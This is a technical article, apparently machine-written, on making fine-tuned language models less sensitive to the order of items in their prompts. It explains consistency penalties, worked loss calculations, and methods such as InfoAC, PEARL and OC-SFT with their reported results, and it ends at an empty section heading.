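# Consistency regularisation against order sensitivity in fine-tuned language models

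## Order sensitivity and how a consistency penalty works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt. Many prompts contain a list whose order carries no meaning, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, a few solved examples, or a batch of documents from a search engine. Order sensitivity is a change in a model's output when parts of its input are reordered without changing the question. An order-invariant model gives exactly the same output for every order of the same items. Consistency regularisation is one way to move a model towards order invariance through fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works. It adds a term to the usual training loss that penalises different outputs for an input and a slightly changed version of it, in this case the same prompt with its items in another order.

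Order sensitivity matters in practice because upstream software often sets the order arbitrarily, and other software may act on the answer without anyone checking it. Both are true of decision models, which choose among listed options in a single pass. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, and all ten lost accuracy under unfavourable orders.

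### One question, two answers

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT both changed their answers to a commonsense benchmark question when the order of the options changed. The question was "Most items in retail stores are what even when they are on sale?", and the options were overpriced, purchase, expensive, park and buying. The two leading candidates were "overpriced" and "expensive", which are close enough in meaning that a person might hesitate too. On another question, GPT-4 correctly answered "hen house" but switched to "outside of bedroom window" after three of the options swapped positions.

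Their explanation is that the model splits its probability between two or three plausible options, and a preference for certain positions then tips the balance. They had to infer the uncertainty indirectly, because they had no confidence figures for either model. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, had such figures for Laya, a small decision model. Reordering mostly affected the questions on which Laya was unsure. In the third of questions where Laya was least confident, it changed 54 per cent of the answers, compared with 8 per cent in the most confident third.

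### Where the order enters

Language models are usually transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called its representation. A stack of layers then updates these representations. In each layer, a step called attention mixes into a token's representation a weighted average of the representations of other tokens. Two features make this step depend on order. A causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, because the model was trained to predict what comes next. A position encoding makes the attention weights depend on the tokens' positions. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the other operations in a transformer and concluded that none of them changes a representation when a document moves, so order can affect the model only through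 the causal mask and the position encoding.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, explain the effect of the mask with a prompt of ten solved examples followed by a test question. The model processes the first example without using the other nine, while the tenth can draw on all nine before it. Moving an example therefore changes its representation, even though its wording stays the same. This also changes the representations available to the test question, which comes last and can draw on all ten examples.

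They also measured this by moving one example through the positions and comparing the final representations of one of its tokens, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. In Llama2-chat-7B, which has a causal mask, the similarity fell as low as about 0.55. In Flan-T5-XL, which lets all the input tokens attend to one another, it typically stayed above 0.90. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison is consistent with the explanation but can't show that the masks caused the difference.

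The mask and the position encoding favour different parts of the text. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the mask alone biases the result towards the beginning of the text, and more so with every layer, because early tokens reach later ones both directly and through all the tokens in between. Common position encodings favour nearby text instead. Their combined effect in a full model with trained weights is hard to predict, as the early experiments showed.

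### The early few-shot finding

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to follow. For instance, a prompt might label "the greatest musicians" positive and "redundant concept" negative, and either example could come first. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. When the models classified snippets of film reviews as positive or negative, some orders gave over 85 per cent accuracy and others about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

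Adding more examples raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely with their order. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on Subj, another classification task. Good orders also did not carry over from one model to the next. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6 per cent with the 0.8-billion version. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label.

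Newer models are also sensitive to order. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Nano, and found that reshuffling a fixed set of examples changed accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.3 for swapping in different examples. For GPT-5 Nano, the order of the examples affected accuracy more than the choice of examples did. Two points is small compared with the swings Lu and colleagues found, but it is an average over random shuffles. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) used a different task and deliberately placed instances with particular labels at particular positions. The gap between the best and worst patterns was at least 40 points for every model tested.

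### The objective

For one training example, the general objective of consistency regularisation is

loss = L_task + λ · D( p(y|x), p(y|x′) )

Here x is the prompt in one order, x′ is the same prompt in another, and p(y|x) is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs y given x. L_task is the task loss, usually −log p(y\*|x), where y\* is the correct answer; it is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. D measures how much p(y|x) and p(y|x′) differ, and equals zero when they match. Whoever runs the training chooses λ, which is zero or larger. The added term, λ · D, is the consistency penalty. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the total. The architecture stays the same, and in use the model still reads each prompt once, in whatever order it arrives.

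The penalty needs a small extension for answers longer than one token. *CORD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) feeds the model the correct answer, compares the two next-token distributions at every token of that answer, and adds up the differences. The paper applies this to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents that a search system, the retriever, has placed in the prompt. Here x is the question with the documents in the retriever's order, and x′ is the same question with the documents rearranged. If the retriever's ranking is a trusted ordering, one that carries useful information, matching a shuffled copy can teach the model to ignore that information.

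There are four common choices for D. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the sum over all outputs of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is large when Q gives almost no probability to something P considers likely, it has no upper limit, and it changes if P and Q are swapped. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which CORD uses, is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

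Squared error is the natural choice when the model produces a score. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) train a model to grade the relevance of each document in a batch, and penalise the squared distance between a document's score in each order and its mean score over the orders. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can be used to compare the network's internal representations, as Xiang and colleagues do with cosine similarity. It can be applied with any form of output, but it is only a proxy for what the user sees. In *R-Drop*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) objected to earlier methods that penalised distances between hidden states, arguing that the final conversion to probabilities heavily distorts those distances. The same objection applies to cosine distance.

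### A worked example

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the letters stick to the content wherever it is listed. In one order the model gives them probabilities (0.8, 0.2), in the other (0.4, 0.6). It picks A, then B. The midpoint is (0.6, 0.4), and

- from the first order to the midpoint: 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092
- from the second order to the midpoint: 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081

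The average of the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, about 0.086 nats. For the same pair, the KL divergence averaged over both directions is 0.358 nats, and the squared difference between the two probabilities of A is 0.16. The same λ therefore gives a different penalty under each choice of D, so values of λ from papers that use different D are not directly comparable.

Now let A be correct and let the task loss cover both orders. It comes to −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 1.14. To see which way training moves things, take the log-odds of A in each order, ln(p/(1−p)), as the quantity that training adjusts. The task loss pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 1−p, which is 0.2 in the first order and 0.6 in the second. The penalty pushes the first down by 0.08 and the second up by 0.10. With λ = 1 the net push is upwards in both cases, 0.12 and 0.70, so both outputs head for the label and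 the one that lags moves faster. With λ above roughly 2.5, the net push on the first output turns downwards, and the model gives up some of a good answer in order to agree with a poor one. (The sum treats the two outputs as free to move separately. In a real network they share every weight.)

The penalty is the same if B is the correct answer, because it doesn't depend on the label. Training on the penalty alone would bring both outputs together near (0.6, 0.4), and the model would give the wrong answer, A, in both orders.

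A one-sided version of the penalty treats one output as a fixed target and moves only the other towards it. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to match the output probabilities or scores of a teacher, where the teacher may be the same model on another input. Using the first order as the teacher raises the second from 0.4 towards 0.8. The choice of teacher is a design decision that can do harm, because using the second order instead would pull a good prediction towards a bad one.

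### What the penalty adds to shuffled training data

An obvious alternative to the consistency penalty is permutation augmentation, which trains on several orders of each example with the same correct answer and has no term comparing the outputs. For two orders the loss is −log p(y\*|x) − log p(y\*|x′), which pushes each output towards the label separately. If both outputs assign probability 1 to the label, they also agree with each other, and the consistency penalty would be zero. In the example above, the label term also accounted for most of the effect at λ = 1.

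Augmentation and the consistency penalty respond differently when the model does not yet put all its probability on the correct answer. Suppose there are three options, A is correct, and the two orders give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Augmentation gives both outputs the same loss because A has probability 0.6 in each, but the penalty is about 0.05 nats because the probabilities of the wrong answers have swapped. If A has probability 0.1 in both orders and the other probabilities also match, augmentation strongly trains the model towards A, while the penalty is zero.

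Unlike augmentation, the penalty doesn't need the correct answer for every example, so it can also be used on unlabelled prompts. But it takes more computation per training step because it needs the model's outputs for two orders in the same step. Augmentation can show the model one order per step and a new one the next time the example comes up, which takes no more computation than ordinary training. Liang and colleagues, whose method also compares two outputs, liken the extra computation to doubling the batch size, and Frohmann and colleagues report that using two orders roughly doubles the computation per training step. Neither method adds computation when the trained model is used. A fair test has to give augmentation the same number of passes through the model, since otherwise a gain credited to the penalty might come from training on more orders.

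### Why something must anchor the model

A model that answers (0.5, 0.5) to every prompt has a consistency penalty of zero, and so does one that always answers A. Both models are useless, but they get the same penalty as a perfect model. Frohmann and colleagues state that in their own method, without the term that ties scores to relevance, the model collapses into a scorer that is consistent but ignores relevance.

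The task loss normally keeps the model from settling on an uninformative output, up to a point that depends on λ. In the worked example, the uninformative output has a task loss of 2 · ln 2, or about 1.39, and no penalty. The inconsistent model has a total loss of 1.14 plus 0.086 · λ, so the uninformative output has the lower total once λ passes about 2.9. A model that is right in both orders has a lower total than either at any λ, but training is not guaranteed to reach it from its starting point.

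The anchor can come from a model instead of human labels. Frohmann and colleagues use scores from a teacher model, which by default is the base model before fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. Both approaches keep the new model close to the old one's behaviour, including its mistakes.

A theoretical argument in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) shows how far the penalty can go without labels. It represents each input as a point and connects two points if the alteration can turn one into the other. Consistency spreads labels along these connections, so one labelled point is enough for every point connected to it. Shuffling connects all the orders of one question but never connects different questions, so in this idealised picture a penalty on an unlabelled question makes the answers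 agree across orders without providing information about which answer is right. The picture leaves out the fact that real networks generalise from one question to another, and it assumes that the alteration never changes the correct answer.

### Where the idea came from

Consistency regularisation was developed in semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels, before it was applied to prompts. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) described Mean Teacher, a method for image classifiers. A student network and a teacher network process the same image with different random noise, and the penalty is the squared error between their outputs. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. With 250 labelled photographs of house numbers, the error rate was 4.35 per cent, compared with 27.77 per cent for training on the labelled images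 alone. With all 73,257 labels, the rates were 2.50 and 2.75 per cent. Tarvainen and Valpola warned that a model which generates its own targets can stop learning anything new if the penalty is weighted too heavily, and they raised the weight gradually from zero.

Xie and colleagues kept the same objective but replaced random noise with realistic alterations, such as translating a review from English into French and back. With 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, they reached an error rate of 4.20 per cent. The best earlier model had a higher error rate, despite using 25,000 labels.

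R-Drop applied the idea to ordinary training with full labels. Liang and colleagues pass each input through the network twice, with a different random set of units switched off each time (dropout). They apply the label loss to both passes and add the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over both directions. This raised the average score of BERT-base on GLUE, a set of eight language tasks, from 82.85 to 84.06. The method described above works the same way, except that it reorders the prompt between passes instead of switching off random units.

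The largest of these gains came where labels were scarce, so a large rise in accuracy would be surprising when fine-tuning on fully labelled prompts. The penalty directly targets variation between orders, which needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

### Three numbers that can disagree

Liu and colleagues define four measures. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all questions and orders. The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that lead to different answers to the same question, and average agreement is one minus this rate. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every order.

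Suppose two models answer ten questions, each presented in two orders. The first model gets six questions right in both orders and four wrong in both, so its average accuracy is 60 per cent, its flip rate is zero and its worst-case accuracy is 60 per cent. The second gets four right in both orders, four right in only one, and two wrong in both. Its average accuracy is also 60 per cent, but its flip rate is 40 per cent and its worst-case accuracy is 40 per cent. A third model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has a flip rate of zero, the best possible score. Average accuracy therefore does not reveal the second model's instability, and a low flip rate does not mean that a model is accurate. Both instability and consistent errors lower worst-case accuracy, but a low value does not show which of them is the cause.

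Khan and L observed this in practice when they fine-tuned Laya twice on the same data, once with the options shuffled and once without. Average accuracy was 86.3 per cent with shuffling and 86.6 per cent without, but the version trained without shuffling changed its answer on 11.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 7.2 per cent for the shuffled version.

The names of these measures are not standard. Khan and L count a question as flipped if any of the tested orders changes the answer, which gives a higher figure than counting pairs whenever there are more than two orders. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), "consistent accuracy" on multiple-choice questions means that the most frequent answer over 24 orders is right, so a model can pass while answering wrongly in many of them. Worst-case accuracy depends on how many orders the experimenter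 tries. Ten options can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so Liu and colleagues try only as many orders as there are options, with each option appearing once in each position. An untested order may produce an error, so their figure is an upper bound, and two such figures are comparable only if they use the same set of orders. A model that samples its answers at random may also contradict itself on an identical prompt, so *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) repeats the same order as a control and counts only the flips beyond those seen in the control.

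The training penalty cannot replace any of these numbers. If one order gives (0.51, 0.49) and the other (0.49, 0.51), the answer flips, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. A change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.6, 0.4) has a much larger divergence, 0.14 nats, without flipping the answer. Since flips are concentrated on the questions where the model is least certain, training can bring the penalty close to zero and still leave many of them.

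## Examples in a prompt: InfoAC and worst-order training in PEARL

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt are convenient for studying order sensitivity because shuffling them usually leaves the task unchanged. Xiang and colleagues developed InfoAC, a training method for this case, in 2024. It makes the model's internal representations more similar across orders and doesn't need the correct answers to the training questions. PEARL, short for permutation-resilient learning, followed in 2025. It searches for an order in which the model does badly and trains the model to give the correct answer in that order.

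### Causal and prefix models

InfoAC grew out of a comparison between causal models, which use the causal mask, and prefix models, in which all parts of the input can attend to one another. Xiang and colleagues tested three prefix models (Flan-T5-XL, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2) and four causal ones (Llama 2 chat and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters). They gave the models ten examples with each test question, in 20 random orders.

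Their main measure is the partial correct ratio. Among questions for which the majority vote (the most frequent answer over the 20 orders) is correct, it is the share that the model gets wrong in at least one order. A question missed in one order counts the same as a question missed in nine.

On SST-5, which asks for one of five sentiment labels for a film review, the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.19 for the prefix models and between 0.45 and 0.58 for the causal ones. On 43 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was between 0.10 and 0.11 for the prefix models and between 0.18 and 0.25 for the causal ones. Differences in accuracy don't explain the gap. Flan-T5-XL and Llama-7B had almost the same majority-vote accuracy on SST-5, 0.489 and 0.490, but their ratios were 0.191 and 0.557.

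These models still differ in more than their masks. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested the mask more directly, using multiple-choice questions about a passage. Moving the passage from the start of the prompt to the end lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in 21 causal models, compared with 2.3 points in Flan-T5 models. Ok and Lee then kept the passage at the start but blocked the answer options from attending to it. Accuracy in the causal models fell from 69.3 to 42.5 per cent, even though the text was in the same order. This is good evidence that the mask can cause order effects, but it applies only partly to examples, because a test question at the end of the prompt can attend to every example in any order, whereas options can't attend to a passage that comes after them.

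Xiang and colleagues decided against removing the causal mask to reduce order sensitivity, because a model trained with the mask does much worse without it unless it is extensively retrained. In *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that methods with full attention among the examples often do worse than ordinary causal ones. They point out that the mask hides each example's answer while the model is predicting it, so the model can learn from every example in a training prompt. With full attention, the model can already see the answer, so it learns nothing useful from predicting it.

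### The two losses in InfoAC

InfoAC keeps the mask and adds two losses. Each training batch consists of one question and ten examples in eight orders, each starting with a different example. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same eight prompts with the examples reversed, so the example that comes first for the model in training comes last for the copy. The copy thus produces a last-place representation for eight of the ten examples. Xiang and colleagues use these representations as targets because the representation of an example in last place can include information from all the others.

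The contrastive term, which they call information augmentation, moves each example's representation towards its target wherever the example stands. For a single token it is, in essence,

−log [ e^cos(h, r) / ( e^cos(h, r) + e^cos(h, q) ) ]

Here h is the token's current representation, r is the copy's representation of the same token in last place, and q is a duplicate of h that training treats as a constant. Contrastive losses usually pull h towards one vector and push it away from another. In this loss, only the pull towards r has an effect, because h and q are identical at each update, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero. The term is therefore a form of representation distillation from a fixed teacher. It already rewards consistency, because all eight orders share the same targets.

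While the mask is in place, later examples can't affect an earlier token, so this can't literally let a token "access information from subsequent tokens", as Xiang and colleagues write. The model can instead learn how last-place representations usually look for this task. This learning doesn't seem to depend on having seen the same examples in training. With SST-5 test examples drawn from a new pool, Llama-7B's partial correct ratio was 0.160, against 0.161 with the pool used in training.

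The consistency term applies to the last token of the whole prompt, whose representation determines the model's next word:

L_con = Σᵢ ( 1 − cos(hᵢ, h̄) )

The sum runs over the eight orders, hᵢ is the representation in order i, and h̄ is the average of all eight representations. Xiang and colleagues add the two terms with λ = 1. They train with LoRA, which here changes only small matrices added to the attention weights. The final layer, which produces the probabilities, stays fixed. Most runs took less than four hours.

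Neither loss uses the correct answer to the question, so the frozen copy has to keep the model from collapsing into a constant output. The frozen copy's targets differ between examples, so a model that gave the same output for all text would have a high contrastive loss.

This protection is indirect, however, because the targets cover the tokens of the examples, while the consistency term acts on the last token of the prompt. The two are linked only through the attention weights that produce both. Xiang and colleagues did not train a model on the consistency term alone, so their results don't show how close such a model would come to collapse.

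### What each term contributed

In the main experiment, Xiang and colleagues tested the four causal models on five datasets: SST-5, SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), QQP (whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing), and two number tasks (continuing a sequence and rounding a decimal). Every test case again had ten examples in 20 orders, and they repeated the experiment with three different pools of examples.

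Averaged over all models and datasets, the partial correct ratio started at 0.40. The contrastive term lowered it by 0.192 and the consistency term by a further 0.079, to about 0.13. This split probably understates the value of consistency, because the contrastive term already matches representations across orders.

The consistency term's effect also varied widely by task. It lowered the ratio by another 0.21 on QQP but by only about 0.01 on SST-2, where little sensitivity remained. On the number tasks, it lowered the ratio by 0.04 or less for the two Llama models and Vicuna-7B.

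Majority-vote accuracy changed little. For Llama-7B on SST-5, it rose from 0.501 to 0.512 with the contrastive term and to 0.518 with both the contrastive and consistency terms. On QQP, the contrastive term raised accuracy by 0.020 on average, but adding the consistency term removed about 0.015 of that gain, even though this was the dataset where it improved stability most. Majority voting also hides errors that affect only a minority of orders.

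The published figures allow a stricter measure, worst-case accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all 20 orders. Any such question must also have a correct majority vote, so worst-case accuracy is the majority-vote accuracy multiplied by one minus the partial correct ratio. With InfoAC, Llama-7B's worst-case accuracy rises from about 22 to 44 per cent on SST-5 and from about 17 to 63 per cent on QQP. These gains are large, but they are measured against models that had no fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues did not include permutation augmentation as a baseline, so some of the improvement might come from training on shuffled prompts in general rather than from InfoAC specifically.

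The benefit of InfoAC on SST-5 shrank as prompts grew. Xiang and colleagues tested the models trained with ten examples on prompts with 4, 20 and 50. InfoAC reduced the partial correct ratio by an average of 69 per cent at 4 examples, 58 per cent at 20 and 42 per cent at 50. For Llama-7B, the ratio after training rose from 0.155 at 4 examples to 0.385 at 50. On the sequence task, the reductions were less regular, at 45, 49 and 40 per cent. Longer prompts were more sensitive to begin with on both tasks, so the relative reduction was smallest where sensitivity was highest.

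### How PEARL searches for harmful orders

A model can score well on average across different orders of the examples in its prompt and still fail badly in a few orders. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Llama-3-8B on two text-generation tasks with two to six examples. Trying every order and picking the worst can cut the model's score to half its average or less on more than 50 per cent of the questions in one task and more than 80 per cent in the other.

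Their remedy comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case in a chosen set of conditions instead of the average. Applied to each training prompt, the goal is

min_θ E [ max_π ℓ(θ; π(p), x, y) ]

where θ stands for the language model's weights, p for the examples, π for an order, x for the question and y for the correct answer. The inner maximum picks the order with the highest loss ℓ, and training then lowers that loss. (The formal definition in Chen and colleagues is weaker than this, because it applies the same rearrangement to every prompt in the dataset. If the examples are in random order to start with, no such rearrangement is worse than another on average. Their algorithm picks an order for each prompt.)

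Even five examples have 120 orders, so computing the maximum at every training step isn't practical. PEARL trains a second, smaller network, the P-Net, to propose bad orders:

1. The P-Net reads the examples, the question and the correct answer, and produces one vector per example.
2. It compares the vectors in pairs and fills a square table of scores. Chen and colleagues interpret each score as how much harder the task would become if those two examples changed places.
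3. It adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a small number called the temperature, and takes exponentials. Then it repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1, a procedure known as the Sinkhorn algorithm.
4. At a low temperature, nearly every entry ends up close to 0 or 1. The table then works as an order, with each row assigning one example to one position.
5. The language model receives the examples in that order and computes its loss.
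6. The P-Net takes one or more steps that raise the loss, and the language model then takes one step that lowers it.

Suppose there are two examples and the score table has 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Without noise, at a temperature of 1, the procedure gives 0.62 on the diagonal and 0.38 off it, a mixture of the two orders. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, the diagonal entries are 0.993. The resulting table is close to a single order but still changes smoothly with the scores, so the P-Net can learn from the language model's loss by ordinary gradient training.

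A blurred table would be a way to raise the loss without finding a bad order, because it mixes the examples' representations together and makes them unreadable. PEARL therefore subtracts a penalty for blur from the quantity that the P-Net maximises, and the full objective is

min_θ max_φ ( L_lm − β · L_ent )

Here φ stands for the P-Net's weights, L_lm is the language model's loss, L_ent is the entropy of the table (how spread out its values are), and β is 1 in the main experiments. The P-Net is not needed after training, so running the model takes no more compute than before.

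*The Power of Order*, a 2026 study of reordered tables, criticises low-temperature Sinkhorn steps as computationally unstable and uses an entropy term to avoid them. In the settings that Chen and colleagues tried, with temperatures from 0.03 to 0.3, the average score changed by at most 0.4 points and the worst-case score by at most 1.0.

### Results on unseen tasks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,950 prompts from 13 tasks and tested it on 400 questions from four other tasks: commonsense questions, dialogue, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and explaining why a character in a story did something. The score is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer. They tried every order of the examples to find the worst case. The table gives the average score over all orders, then the worst-case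 score.

| Training method | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 59.7 / 30.6 |
| Shuffled examples | 57.5 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 57.7 / 31.8 |
| Several example sets, loss averaged | 53.5 / 44.4 | 55.3 / 39.8 | 56.0 / 32.4 |
| InfoAC | 55.7 / 47.6 | 56.3 / 39.5 | 58.6 / 33.0 |
| PEARL | 62.9 / 56.4 | 63.1 / 46.9 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

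PEARL has the best score in every column, on both measures. With four examples, its worst-case score is 9.0 points above ordinary fine-tuning, a relative gain of 29 per cent. Of those 9.0 points, 3.4 come from a higher average and 5.6 from a smaller gap between average and worst case. With two examples, the average rises by 5.6 points and the gap narrows by only 1.4. Much of PEARL's benefit is therefore better performance in any order, and Chen and colleagues found that even its best-case scores were higher. They suggest that a strong model learns little more from random orders after the first pass through the data, so difficult orders are more useful for training.

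The gains extend to other models, with exceptions. Worst-case scores with four examples rose from 50.4 to 57.1 for Mistral-7B, from 46.5 to 52.5 for Gemma-7B and from 19.9 to 31.6 for Llama-2-7B. On the dialogue task, however, PEARL made Gemma worse at every prompt length tested. With four examples, its average score fell from 71.4 to 60.7 and its worst-case score from 41.1 to 38.9.

PEARL also improved worst-case performance on prompts much longer than those used in training. Llama-3-8B, trained with PEARL on five-example prompts, had a worst-case score of 28.2 with 64 examples, compared with 20.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. That was still about 42 points below its average of 70.4. The true worst-case score may be even lower, since it is impossible to test every order of 64 examples.

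### Average disagreement or the worst order

The consistency penalty and worst-order training affect a model differently. In the earlier worked example, the correct answer A had probability 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other. A consistency penalty with a large λ lowers the 0.8, while worst-order training raises the 0.4 and doesn't directly change the other order's output. When both orders agree on a wrong answer, the penalty has no effect, but the worst-order loss still moves the model towards the right one.

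Worst-order training also offers a guarantee that a consistency penalty does not. If the highest loss over all orders of a question is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct answer has a probability above one half in every order, so reordering cannot change the model's choice. In practice, the P-Net may miss the worst order, which then goes untrained and may have a loss above this threshold. Unlike InfoAC, PEARL needs a correct answer for every training question. It also does not penalise switching between wrong answers if the loss stays the same.

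In the table, ordinary fine-tuning loses 49 per cent of its average score in the worst order of four examples, shuffled training 45 per cent, InfoAC 44 per cent and PEARL 37 per cent. InfoAC and shuffled training are nearly tied at all three prompt lengths, so the penalty, despite its large gains over untrained models, shows no clear gain over plain augmentation. One possible reason is that Xiang and colleagues trained and tested InfoAC on the same task each time. If the contrastive term mostly teaches the model what last-place representations look like for that task, it should help less on a new one.

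InfoAC compares internal representations, and Chen and colleagues did not test a penalty on output probabilities combined with a loss on the correct answer, so their results do not show that training on the worst order beats penalising disagreement in general. They present the averaged-loss method in the table as the counterpart to worst-case training, but it varies which examples appear in the prompt as well as their order. Each update of the P-Net also needs another pass through the language model, and they do not report a comparison in which shuffled training gets the same number of passes.

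Both studies also treat every order as equally valid. Neither tests prompts whose examples build on one another, where a model trained to ignore order might lose something useful. The largest models trained in either study have 13 billion parameters, and neither study tests its trained models on summaries or code.

Later work on newer models has not filled these gaps. Li and colleagues searched for good orders instead of training the models. Trying 64 to 128 orders on a set of labelled questions was enough to get close to the best accuracy available. The search has to start again for each task, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, used reinforcement learning to train newer models on shuffled examples, but did not compare their method with InfoAC or PEARL. Chen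 and colleagues' run of InfoAC on Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, seems to be the only independent test of either method.

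## Candidates scored together: isolating the penalty in OC-SFT

The studies of InfoAC and PEARL left open whether a consistency penalty adds anything to training on shuffled prompts (permutation augmentation) when both methods get the same number of passes through the model. Frohmann and colleagues made that comparison in August 2026 on a different task, scoring a list of candidates. They fine-tuned the same base model on labels from the same teacher and changed only the training objective. Their version of the penalty is called OC-SFT (order-consistency supervised fine-tuning). On search results, permutation augmentation alone achieved about two thirds of OC-SFT's gain in stability over ordinary training. On two other tasks, the shares were about one sixth and five sixths.

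### One prompt, many scores

Many search systems use a language model to rerank results from a search method that needs less computation. The model can score each candidate in a separate prompt, which rules out any effect of order, or score several in one prompt. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated scoring helps more when candidates share a prompt. On a legal search task, averaging 15 scores per passage raised GPT-4o's ranking quality from 43.8 to 51.3 points out of 100 with shared prompts, but only from 44.9 to 46.8 with one passage per prompt. Sharing also saves computation, because the model processes the instructions once for the whole batch. But each score then depends on the other candidates and their order.

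In the main experiment of Frohmann and colleagues, each prompt contains a query, 20 numbered passages and an instruction to grade each passage from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (a complete answer). A search engine supplies 100 passages per query, so each query needs five prompts. Each prompt ends with a ready-made list of grades, all set to 0. The researchers take the probabilities that the model assigns to 0, 1, 2 and 3 at each place in the list, rather than having it write the grades. A passage's score is its expected grade divided by 3. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give an expected grade of 2.0 and a score of 0.67.

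Filling the ready-made list with 3s instead of 0s made the untrained model less accurate and more sensitive to order. The instability figures below therefore depend on how the scores were obtained, although every method in the comparison obtains them the same way.

### Why equal rankings can lead to different decisions

The usual measure of a reranker is nDCG@10. It adds up the relevance of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower ones, and divides by the best possible total, so a perfect ranking gets 1. The measure depends only on the order of the results, but other software may use the reranker's scores, for instance to keep every passage above a threshold.

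Suppose a model scores passages A and B in both orders, and the threshold is 0.5:

| | A listed first | B listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Score of B | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

A ranks above B both times, so nDCG is the same, but the software keeps only A in one case and both passages in the other. The overlap between the two kept sets, meaning the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in at least one, is one half.

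Reordering the candidates can move useful passages, as well as marginal ones, in or out of the kept set. In the experiments, about 22 per cent of the passages that moved were relevant, compared with 44 per cent of those kept under both orders.

### The average, the residual and the loss

Frohmann and colleagues split each score into two parts:

f(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π)

Here x is the query with its set of candidates, π is the order, and μ is the average score over all orders. The residual δ is the score minus μ, so it averages zero over the orders. In the example, A has an average of 0.70 and residuals of +0.10 and −0.10, while B has an average of 0.48 and residuals of −0.08 and +0.08. An order-invariant scorer would output μ for every order.

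OC-SFT scores the same candidates in N random orders and minimises

loss = mean_d ( s₁(d) − y(d) )² + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ mean_d ( sᵢ(d) − s̄(d) )²

where sᵢ(d) is the score of candidate d in order i, s̄(d) is its mean score over the N orders, and y(d) is the teacher's score. The first term is the anchor. It ties the scores to relevance, but only in the first of the random orders. The second term is the variance of each candidate's score across orders, averaged over the candidates. It penalises the residual and leaves the average free to move.

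With two orders, the variance of a candidate's scores is a quarter of their squared difference. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) uses this identity to measure instability. In the example, the variance is 0.20²/4 = 0.0100 for A and 0.16²/4 = 0.0064 for B, which average 0.0082. If the teacher's scores are 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, the anchor on the order with A first is 0.0100. With λ = 5, the total loss is 0.0100 + 5 × 0.0082 = 0.051.

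As with flipped answers, a small penalty doesn't rule out a changed decision, because a candidate's score may lie very close to the threshold.

### What augmentation already contains

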